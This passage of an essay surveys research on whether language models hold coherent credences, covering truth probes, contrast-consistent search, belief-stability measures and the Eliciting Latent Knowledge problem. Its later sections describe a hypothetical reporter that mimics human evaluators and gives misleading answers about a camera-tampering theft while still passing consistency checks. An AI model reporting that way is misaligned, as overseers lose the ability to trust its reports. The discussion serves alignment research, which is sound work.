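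Their accuracy figures make it hard to accept their suggestion that the model has a coherent belief from the start but needs time to access it. Without the five starting answers, the model's long-run frequencies gave the right answer to 50% of the common-sense questions, whereas the same model was right on 78% when asked directly. If those frequencies reflected its real belief, its first reply would be much more accurate than its belief. It is more likely that the instruction to keep answering changed the task. The prompt illustrated the format with a varied string of letters, which may have led the model to vary its answers. Starting with five ordinary answers restored the accuracy to 78%, but the model could have achieved this by copying them.

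Passing the test is also weak evidence of a belief. An urn could pass it too. It starts with one ball marked "France" and one marked "Germany", and someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another with the same label. The chance of drawing "France" starts at 1/2 and, after the first draw, becomes 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so its expected value stays at 1/2. The urn satisfies the martingale condition exactly and its proportions converge, but it contains no information about the author. A model that only imitated the frequencies of its earlier answers would behave the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a fully Bayesian interpretation, and that reducing the drift did not consistently make the probabilities more accurate.

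A model that fails the test may still have a credence. People who are asked the same question twice often infer that their first answer was wrong, and a model trained on human conversations may do the same. Its probabilities would then drift because it treated the repetition as evidence.

Answers from separate conversations cannot drift, because the model starts from the same prompt each time, so their frequencies approach a fixed distribution whether or not it expresses a belief. A better test of belief is whether the frequencies predict what the model does elsewhere, as the hidden numbers in Smolin and Wilder's experiment did. If a model names France in 60% of conversations and 60% is its credence, it should usually buy a ticket that pays 1 for France at a price of 0.50 and refuse it at 0.70. If it names France 69% of the time but stops buying at about 0.60, its bets are a better guide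 to its credence than the frequencies, which exaggerate its confidence.

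## Probes of internal representations

Token probabilities, stated numbers and sampled answers all come from a model's output, so the form of the question may already have distorted them. A probe uses the model's activations instead. If all the answers come from one set of credences, a probe might detect it before the options or the wording affect the reply.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole statement. The result is a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical probe:

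$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $h$ over the training statements, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts $w$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because $p$ depends only on how far the activations lie along it. For example, with two activations, $w = (2, 1)$ and $h-\mu = (0.5, -0.6)$ would give a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60.

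In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes detect a distinction already in the model or create it. They trained four types of probe on statements about animals. With Llama-3.1-8B's real weights, every probe ranked the true statement above the false one in all pairs. With random weights, the probes did so in 50% to 58% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

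A probe may return 0.60 when the model's credence is different, because the probe is trained on labels that describe the world rather than the model's credences. If a model is too confident that authors are French, training the probe on correct labels will tend to remove that bias from the probe's output. The probe may then be more accurate than the model's own credences.

### Contrast-consistent search

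Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values:

1. The researcher answers each yes/no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both texts.
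2. The software subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word.
3. It trains a probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, with the aim of minimising the average loss

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

4. The probability of "yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$.

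The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from returning 0.5 for everything. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, though they also describe a way to make this choice without labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt that began with wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

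The method assumes a partition with two cells. Its loss assumes that one of the two answers is true, although Burns and colleagues say the answers need only be mutually exclusive. Suppose a researcher contrasts Berlin with Paris in the birthplace example, where Lyon is also possible. The correct credences, 0.40 and 0.35, give a loss of $(0.40-0.65)^2 + 0.35^2$, or about 0.19, while credences of 1 for Berlin and 0 for Paris give a loss of zero.

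Even with two cells, the loss favours certainty. A probe that returns credences of 0.60 in France and 0.40 in its negation has a loss of 0.16, compared with 0 for one that returns 1 and 0. The method can therefore sort statements into true and false, but its probabilities are poor estimates of credences.

The loss also treats each question separately. A probe could answer "yes" with certainty to separate questions about Berlin, Paris and Lyon, and the loss would still be zero. A researcher could add a penalty for any gap between the probability for France and the sum of the probabilities for its cities. But additivity would then be evidence about the model only if it also held on questions the probe wasn't trained on.

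### Other features that satisfy the constraint

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that contrast-consistent search does not single out knowledge. A probe can instead track any yes/no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number on the researcher's list. Suppose the probe sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for questions with the feature, and does the reverse for the rest. The two values add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero for every question.

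The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the probes found by contrast-consistent search instead identified the random word every time.

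In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of classifying the review. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times. Simple clustering of the same activations gave similar results, which suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the "Yes"/"No" difference is gone, and that this assumption may not hold.

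Alice is the more serious problem for anyone looking for a model's credences, because a coherent set of probabilities inside the model may belong to a character like Alice that the model is representing. Finding such a set would therefore not be enough to establish the single-credence view.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like. They treat each standard as a matter of degree and argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. The last column of the table shows how the standards apply to partition-dependent credences.

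| Standard | Requirement | Do partition-dependent credences meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right on facts the model should know | They can |
| Coherence | Obeys the probability axioms and survives rewording | No, because additivity fails across partitions |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works in every subject | They can |
| Use | The model uses it to produce its output | They can |

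Partition-dependent credences differ little in accuracy from coherent ones. Suppose a model is asked where an author was born, and it gives Paris 0.35 and Lyon 0.25 on the city question but France 0.53 on the country question. Moving each number by about 0.023 (to 0.327, 0.227 and 0.553) makes the city credences sum to the country credence. This lowers the total squared error wherever the author was born, but only by about 0.0016. A test of accuracy would need a great many cases to detect this difference.

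These probabilities fail the standard of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want to be able to understand a model as having roughly one view of the world, which already favours the single-credence view. A defender of partition-dependent credences could reply that the probabilities are coherent on each question, and that people's credences are not perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein accept the second point, so a gap of 0.07 would make a representation less belief-like without disqualifying it. A gap of 0.67, as in the guitar case, would be much harder to excuse.

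Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth direction by editing activations along it and seeing whether the model's answers change, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did with true and false statements. If a model has separate credences for a question about countries and a question about cities, lowering its value for France on the country question should change its bets on France for that question but leave its answers to the city question the same.

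### Tests of transfer

If a truth direction is a general record of what a model takes to be true, a probe trained on one form of statement should also work on others. Early probes often failed to do so. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

Bao and colleagues suspected that probes fail to generalize because of the models, not the probes themselves. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts. A probe passed if it ranked more than half of the true–false pairs correctly, which is a low bar. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B and passed on four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. They passed on five for Llama-3.1-70B and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. The type of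 probe made little difference in the better models, which supports this explanation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on exam questions, trivia questions, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse on "or" in three topics. When the model sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, 55% of the answers were right. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

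The "or" statements resemble the merged options in the regrouping experiments, but the test checked ranking, not additivity. Squaring every probability would preserve the ranking but turn 0.35 for Paris, 0.25 for Lyon and 0.60 for France into 0.12, 0.06 and 0.36, so the first two would no longer sum to the third.

Poulis and colleagues gave four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters either a bare statement or the same statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and trained a separate probe for each format. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles, and in some layers, probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate on the question format. Several differently worded instructions to judge the statement produced closely aligned directions.

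Both formats concern the same two possibilities, that the statement is true and that it is false, so partition dependence can't explain the difference. The difference also doesn't show that the model's credences changed, because a model could store the same value along two different directions. Storing it that way would count against uniformity but not against coherence.

Poulis and colleagues also found that in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked almost all the negated pairs the wrong way round. It may have detected whether a city and a country belonged together, which would make the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" look false. From the middle layers onwards, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Probes also did poorly on a harder version of the task they were trained on. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a country ranked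 only 57% of pairs correctly when there were five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city task ranked 82% correctly.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, compared activations directly. They tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, and varied the paraphrase, format, context and language of each question, for a total of 76,766 queries. They recorded the activations just before the answer and calculated

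$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

Here $d$ is how far an item's activations moved from those for the original question, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. Before measuring $d$, the researchers removed any shift, rotation or rescaling that all items shared. These shared changes accounted for 93% to 96% of the squared movement, so most of the movement was not specific to individual facts.

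The remaining movement was still large. A stability of 0.5 means that an item moved as far as the typical distance between two items, and nine of the 16 models averaged below 0.5 on facts. The averages ranged from 0.30 for OLMo-2-1B to 0.64 for Llama3-70B. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

The measure predicts behaviour. Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on new versions was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. The researchers also replaced the activations for an altered question with those for the original question about the same item. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different item of the same type.

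Shi and colleagues measured how far the activations moved, but activations can move without a change in credence, because two distant states can give France the same probability. Just before answering, a model's activations also reflect the word it is about to produce, which differs between English and French.

### What a failure to transfer means

If a probe trained on the city question fails on the country question, it may have learned a feature that just happened to correlate with truth in statements about cities. The failure could also mean that the model stores the same credence along a different direction, or that its credence differs between the two questions.

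Training a new probe on the country question shows whether the model's internal representations contain the information at all, as they did in the five-city task. Training one probe on both questions is more informative, because if it works well on both, the original probe was poor.

Neither control shows whether the credences themselves differ, because calibrating a probe to the labels can remove the difference from its output. Suppose 600 of 1,000 authors were born in France, and the model's credence in France averages 0.60 on the city question and 0.53 on the country question. A new probe calibrated on the country question will still return 0.60 on average, because 60% of the authors were born in France, so it will not detect the model's partition dependence.

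A better control would keep the original probe and align the activations, as Shi and colleagues did. A researcher could fit the alignment on authors whose birthplace the model knows well, so its credences should be close to 0 or 1 on both questions. The same alignment would then let the original probe read the new activations in uncertain cases. An average of 0.60 for France would support the single-credence view, and 0.53 would support partition-dependent credence.

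The researcher would also need to repeat the procedure with two wordings of the city question. If the probe's readings also differ by 0.07 between these wordings, the method is not precise enough to detect an effect of the partition. The researcher could then edit the activations to test whether the model uses the value that the probe reads. None of the three transfer studies made this comparison.

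### How well a belief survives alongside others

Leitgeb's theory requires a belief to stay probable when a person learns anything compatible with it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) turns this requirement into a score. It uses a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, with "neither" covering statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The paper treats the model as believing statements the probe classifies as true and disbelieving those it classifies as false.

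For each believed statement $P$ and each other statement $x$ that the model doesn't disbelieve, the researchers wrote "Given $x$, $P$." A second probe estimated the probability that this sentence is true. The graded stability of $P$ is the share of the statements $x$ for which the estimate stays above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

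The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the model believes.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The average stability of a model's beliefs was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, though the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

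The estimate differs from ordinary conditional probability. In training, "Given $x$, $P$" had the same label as $P$ unless $x$ was false, when it was labeled "neither". If the probabilities are coherent, the estimate is therefore the probability that $P$ is true and $x$ is not false. In the birthplace example, the probability of Paris given France is 0.35/0.60, or 0.58, but the estimate would be 0.35.

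An irrelevant statement can also lower the estimate if it is doubtful. If $P$ has a probability of 0.90 and an unrelated $x$ has a 40% chance of being false, the estimate is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Dies and colleagues chose this estimator so that a shift from "true" to "neither" would count against a belief. A second estimator, which leaves out the "neither" cases, ranked beliefs in broadly the same order but put most scores close to 1, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

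To test coherence, the researchers asked whether a single joint distribution could produce the probabilities they had measured for $P$, $x$ and the conditional sentence. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly. But the typical adjustment needed to make a pair pass was small: 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. This is encouraging for the single-credence view, but the test covers one pair at a time and doesn't account for statements that exclude each other, so Berlin, Paris and Lyon could each have a probability of 0.60 and still pass.

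Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts resistance to pressure. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs. But the link is weak, since the difference was usually only 0.01 to 0.03, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the 95% interval included zero. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge would look less resistant.

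A belief's stability score depends on which other statements are on the list. If a belief survives three of four statements, its stability is 0.75. Adding four harmless statements raises this to 0.875 without any change in the model. The threshold $t$ also depends on the list, because removing the weakest belief can raise it, which may lower the stability of all the others. Dies and colleagues accept that differences between subjects partly reflect which statements each set contains.

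In Leitgeb's theory, stability also varies with the partition, even though the credences stay fixed. A score that varies with the list of statements is therefore not evidence that credences depend on the partition. The list is also not a partition, because many of its statements can be true together.

An earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), changed which statements counted as true. In one version, the researchers relabelled statements about fictional or invented things as true, retrained the probe and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The model's activations were the same before and after, so any lost "beliefs" came from the probe's new labels. In another version, they put 100 such statements in the prompt. When the statements used unfamiliar invented names, models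 often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted before. This is better evidence of instability, though such a prompt may lead a model to answer as if within a fiction.

### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes cannot establish what a model believes, partly because a probe finds the concepts its designers look for. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe.

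Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with other commitments, so both could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief responds to evidence and acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede think that probes have the same difficulty with fragmented beliefs, which can be detected only by observing an agent in many contexts. They recommend starting with behaviour across different prompts, tools and conversation histories, and they expect work on models' internals to supply the smaller part of the explanation.

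Herrmann and Levinstein had already argued for emphasising internal representations over behaviour. A language model's behaviour is limited, and nobody can pay it for a good forecast, so the usual ways of eliciting honest credences don't work. But researchers can inspect and edit all of its activations and start each test from the same state. Smolin and Wilder's experiment weakens the first part of this argument, because imaginary bets were enough to reveal a stable number behind the best models' decisions.

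Friedman and Duede's objection is strong against a probe used in only one setting, but researchers can also run a probe while varying the stakes of a mistake. If raising the stakes changes the model's decision but not the probe's reading for "The patient has kidney disease", the reading behaves like a credence and not like acceptance. Researchers could also check whether the reading matches the hidden number that Smolin and Wilder infer from behaviour. A match across several partitions would be much better evidence than either method alone.

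Behaviour also can't reveal a credence gap, since asking about Lyon closes it, so researchers will still need the model's activations for that.

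## What follows for eliciting latent knowledge

People who rely on an AI system may need it to tell them things they cannot check themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, ask how to train a system to report what it knows in such cases. If the system's credences depend on the question, it is less clear what an honest report would contain.

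### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI system that runs it contains a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that should lead to good-looking footage.

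Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a theft. But the predictor would have to take the tampering into account to forecast the false footage correctly, so in some sense it has the information the owner wants.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers hard questions correctly. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor's model of the situation contains into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage.

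People are right about the easy cases, so both reporters answer them the same way. If a theft leaves no visible trace, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes even in the training cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The argument doesn't show that ordinary training produces simulators. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they count any plausible situation where a method could fail as an objection to it.

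### Two models of the world

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, while the owner distinguishes only three places where the diamond could be: in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Translation is easy in this case because the reporter can find the diamond's coordinates and check which of the three places contains them.

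Christiano's formal treatment gives the human and the AI one model each. The human's model has a set $S$ of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution $P$ over them, and a function $O$ that gives the footage each history would produce. The AI's model has its own $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$, and the two models share only the set of possible footage. A function $c$ translates each of the AI's histories into one of the human's. After footage $\omega$, the two reporters answer from different probability distributions over $S$:

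$$\text{translator: } c\big(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)$$

The translator draws its conclusions in the AI's model and then converts them. The simulator takes only the footage from the AI's model and draws its conclusions in the human's model. Suppose the diamond is in the vault in one of the AI's histories and the camera has been hacked in another, but both histories produce identical footage. The function $c$ distinguishes the two histories. The simulator gives the same answer for both, usually that the diamond is there, because people expect cameras to work.

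The simulator may also be easier to learn. It needs only the two models, while the translator also needs $c$, which could be complicated. Christiano is not very confident in this argument, since $c$ may be simple.

The human's question divides $S$ into cells, and $c$ carries this division over to $S'$. One of the AI's histories belongs to the cell "in the vault" if its translation is a history where the diamond is in the vault. As long as each of the AI's histories has exactly one translation, the human's question also partitions the AI's possibilities, though often very coarsely. For an AI that models bacteria, each answer to "Is Alice sick?" covers a vast number of bacterial states that a person who has never heard of bacteria cannot tell apart.

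Some cases do not fit any of a question's cells. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" describes her well. A thief might cut the diamond in two and leave half of it in the vault. "Is the diamond in the vault?" does not partition the AI's possibilities until somebody decides where such cases belong. The AI may also lack a distinction that the human makes, for instance between mined and laboratory-grown diamonds. Its credences then determine a total probability for the two kinds, but not how to divide it between them.

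Christiano is fairly unconcerned about distinctions that are lost when a model's knowledge is translated into human terms. He tentatively thinks that events people cannot describe are a problem only if they have consequences people can describe, and the owner can ask about those consequences. He worries more about false footage, where the owner understands the relevant distinction and still gets the wrong answer.

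### What would change for the owner

If only full belief depends on the question, the model's credences stay the same from one question to the next, but an honest answer can still mislead. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.40 to the diamond being in the vault, 0.35 to its being in the robber's pack and 0.25 to its being in a foreign country. A model that reports its best guess will answer "in the vault" if the owner asks where the diamond is, but "no" if the owner asks whether it is in the vault. An owner who asks only the first question will not learn that the diamond is probably gone.

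A true answer can also mislead. The question "Does the camera show a diamond?" groups all histories in which the footage shows a diamond into one cell, including those where the footage is false. "Yes" can therefore be true without telling the owner whether the diamond is actually there. Asking finer questions, and asking for probabilities instead of best guesses, can fix this only if the owner can think of the right distinctions.

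Partition-dependent credence would be harder to handle. "How probable does the model think it is that the diamond is there?" would have no answer until somebody named a partition or a rule for combining several. One rule is to trust the finest question because it mentions the most possibilities, but in Joy's experiment this helped one system and hurt the other. Another is to estimate a support function and remove its bias, which works only if the bias is simple. A cautious owner could also act on whichever answer gives theft the highest probability. That is sensible when a theft would be a serious loss, but it only guides the owner's decision and doesn't identify what the model believes.

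If models have credence gaps, asking about tampering may create the credence that the model then reports. The report could still be accurate, as when a doctor's question leads a patient to notice a symptom. But it would not be evidence that the model had taken tampering into account earlier, for example when it chose its actions. The question might also influence the answer by suggesting that somebody suspects tampering.

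Such a gap is unlikely in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, its probabilities must reflect the tampering somewhere, whether or not anybody asks about it. A gap is more plausible for facts that don't affect the footage, such as the robber's name. The argument about tampering doesn't extend to the reporter, which could answer the question about the diamond without using anything the predictor has computed about the camera.

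### An impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem of the two reporters into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the facts in a situation, an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows show what causes what and what the agent can observe when it decides. The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

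- Developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they observe. An evaluator forms a best guess about the truth, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise.
- The trained agent is fully capable, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every training situation.
- An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable.
- The agent and the developers use the same variables, and the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes.

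Suppose the evaluator is always right in the training situations but would be wrong in some others. By the theorem, a training method that is indifferent between all fully capable agents may then produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer that is most probably true with one that rewards whatever answer the evaluator would give. These answers are always the same in the training situations, so an agent with the second goal earns full reward there. A training method that doesn't distinguish between fully capable agents may therefore produce this agent. In a situation where the evaluator would be wrong, it gives the same wrong answer.

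Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to judge whether programs are correct. An engineer labels all the training programs accurately. The agent may learn either to recognise correct programs or to predict the engineer's verdict, and its judgements will look the same in both cases until it is given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

In a companion theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every fully capable agent is then dishonest, because it gets more reward by repeating the mistakes than by avoiding them.

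The main theorem follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. It makes the argument from the vault precise but does not estimate how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that choose between agents by something other than their answers, such as by using interpretability tools to give feedback. Real training is not indifferent, because it finds some solutions more easily than others. That would help if honest agents were easier to find than simulators, but Christiano suspects that simulators may be easier to find.

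None of this depends on whether beliefs are relative to questions, so establishing the single-credence view would not remove the problem. The agent in the theorem has a single coherent probability distribution, and the proof works for a plain yes/no question.

The definition of honesty depends on the question, since an agent's most probable answers to "Where is the diamond?" and "Is it in the vault?" can conflict. Friedl and colleagues note that a question put to an uncertain agent can also be read in other ways, such as a request for its credence, and that honesty would then need a different definition. Asking for credences would remove the conflict, but the same kind of simulator could still arise and report how likely the evaluator is to conclude that the diamond is present.

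The theorem also applies only when the agent's and the developers' models share the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponded to the question.

### Comparing coarse and fine answers

An owner can at least find out whether a reporter's answers fit together. The experiments on regrouped options and reworded questions suggest the following procedure:

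1. List the distinctions that would change the owner's decision, and combine them into cells of which exactly one is true.
2. Ask the coarse question and the fine question in separate new conversations.
3. Repeat each question in several wordings that keep the same cells, and measure how much the answers vary.
4. Add up the fine probabilities that belong to each coarse cell, and compare the sums with the coarse answers.
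5. Do the same for vaults where the facts are known, to find out how large a gap the longer list causes by itself.

Suppose the coarse question is whether the diamond is present, and the reporter answers 0.90. The fine question also asks whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The reporter gives these answers (all the numbers are invented):

| | Camera untouched | Camera tampered with | Total |
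|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Diamond absent | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

"Present" gets 0.90 on the coarse question and 0.60 on the fine one, a gap of 0.30. Suppose five wordings of the coarse question give 0.92, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, and five wordings of the fine one give totals of 0.63, 0.57, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.013, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

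A general tendency towards equal shares can't explain it either. Suppose every item on a list gets the same bonus, as in one of Ahn and Ergin's examples. The least likely item on the fine list got only 0.02, so the bonus can be at most 0.02 of the total on that list. A bonus of that size would lower "present" from 0.90 to about 0.88.

The fine answers also help to locate the disagreement. They imply that the probability that the diamond is present is 0.55/0.57 = 0.965 if the camera is untouched and 0.05/0.43 = 0.116 if it is not. A reporter that used these two figures would give "present" 0.90 only if it put the chance of tampering at about 8%, not the 43% implied by the fine answers. The owner should therefore ask about tampering in another new conversation. If the answer is about 0.43, the reporter has the higher estimate but fails to use it when the question is only about the diamond.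 If it is about 0.08, the answers to the two short questions agree, and the four-item list is the exception.

A reporter may also have learned to imitate people on some questions but not others. "Is the diamond there?" is probably much more common in its training than a question with four cells, so the reporter may answer the familiar question as a human would and draw on the predictor for the unfamiliar one.

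The gap affects whether the owner should send a guard. If a guard is worth sending whenever the chance of theft is above 20%, the owner should send one according to the fine answer but not according to the coarse one. The gap is a sign of error but, as in Potash's experiment, it doesn't show which answer is worse. Sending the guard seems right here, because a wasted trip is a small loss compared with a stolen diamond.

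Simpler checks would not reveal the problem. If the owner asked for the probability that the diamond is absent and got 0.10, the two coarse answers would add up to 1. The frontier models in Potash's experiment passed checks like this almost everywhere and failed mainly when they had to reason about a hidden factor. His tests cost between $1 and $70 per model, with at least 1,590 prompts for each.

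Such a check may reveal fewer inconsistencies when models reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but were consistent over ten pieces of evidence when they reasoned first. Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a model starts by assuming an 8% chance of tampering and that is too low, it can calculate carefully and arrive at coherent probabilities that are each too optimistic.

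### A simulator that passes

Suppose a person who watched the footage would assign probabilities of 0.88 to "present, untouched", 0.02 to "present, tampered with", 0.03 to "absent, untouched" and 0.07 to "absent, tampered with". A human simulator that reports these numbers gives "present" a total of 0.90 on both the fine and the coarse question. It passes every check in the procedure, even if the predictor's own probability of theft is 0.40.

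In Christiano's formula, the simulator answers from $P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)$. This is an ordinary probability distribution, so the simulator's answers add up to 1 on every partition of the human's possibilities. The direct translator's answers do too, so a coherence check cannot distinguish the two. Contrast-consistent search has a similar weakness, because a probe can satisfy the method's constraint without tracking truth.

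Real people are less coherent than this formula. The car mechanics who underestimated the faults missing from their diagram would probably also underestimate tampering until somebody mentioned it. The procedure can therefore expose a simulator that faithfully imitates such people, because its answers would show a gap, but it can't expose one that imitates a perfectly consistent person.

Training may not remove the second kind either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small language models on artificial texts of mixed quality. He argues that training favours whichever account of the texts is shorter and more consistent, and so favours the truth only when the false alternatives are harder to compress. Random mistakes are harder to compress than mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as "the diamond is wherever the camera shows it".

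To tell the two reporters apart, the owner needs cases where people would be wrong and the truth is known. An experimenter could stage thefts that leave perfect footage and check whether the reporter detects them. A human simulator would fail this test, but a reporter that passes might still be simulating somebody better informed, such as the experimenter. Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because a reporter can give good answers about every staged theft and bad answers about thefts that would also fool the experimenter.

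The owner could also compare the reporter's answers with the system's decisions, much as Smolin and Wilder compared stated probabilities with choices. If the system sends a guard whenever theft is more than 20% likely, and it sends one while the reporter puts theft at 10%, the reporter has left something out. But if credences depend on the partition, the decision has to involve the camera as well as the diamond, because a bet on the diamond alone may produce the coarse answer again.

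### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building coherence into a system from the start. The design, called Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Scientist AI centres on a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. Training is meant to bring these estimates as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting distribution and the data. Training does not reward the predictor for its answers' effects on the world.

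Before training, software would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. It would record "The guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" as a fact. It would mark "The diamond is in the vault" as a latent statement, which may be true or false and which the predictor must give a probability. The owner can then ask about the diamond itself instead of what a guard would say about it. This is meant to produce a direct translator.

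A second component, the explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for the data, such as that somebody has tampered with the camera in the vault. The predictor estimates the probability that this statement is true, and the probability that the diamond is present if it is true and if it is false. The system then takes the weighted average, which with the invented numbers is 0.43 × 0.116 + 0.57 × 0.965 = 0.60. If the predictor gives 0.90 when asked directly whether the diamond is present, the training objective penalises the inconsistency.

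The posterior is a single probability distribution over all statements and their combinations. A predictor that matched it exactly would have no partition-dependent credences. Bengio and colleagues do not expect an exact match, and they describe the predictor's quick, direct answers as potentially incoherent. Incoherent answers could affect the guardrail in their design, which blocks an action if the predicted risk of harm is too high. If the guardrail blocked any plan with more than a 20% risk of theft, it would allow the plan in the example based on the coarse answer and block it based on the fine one.

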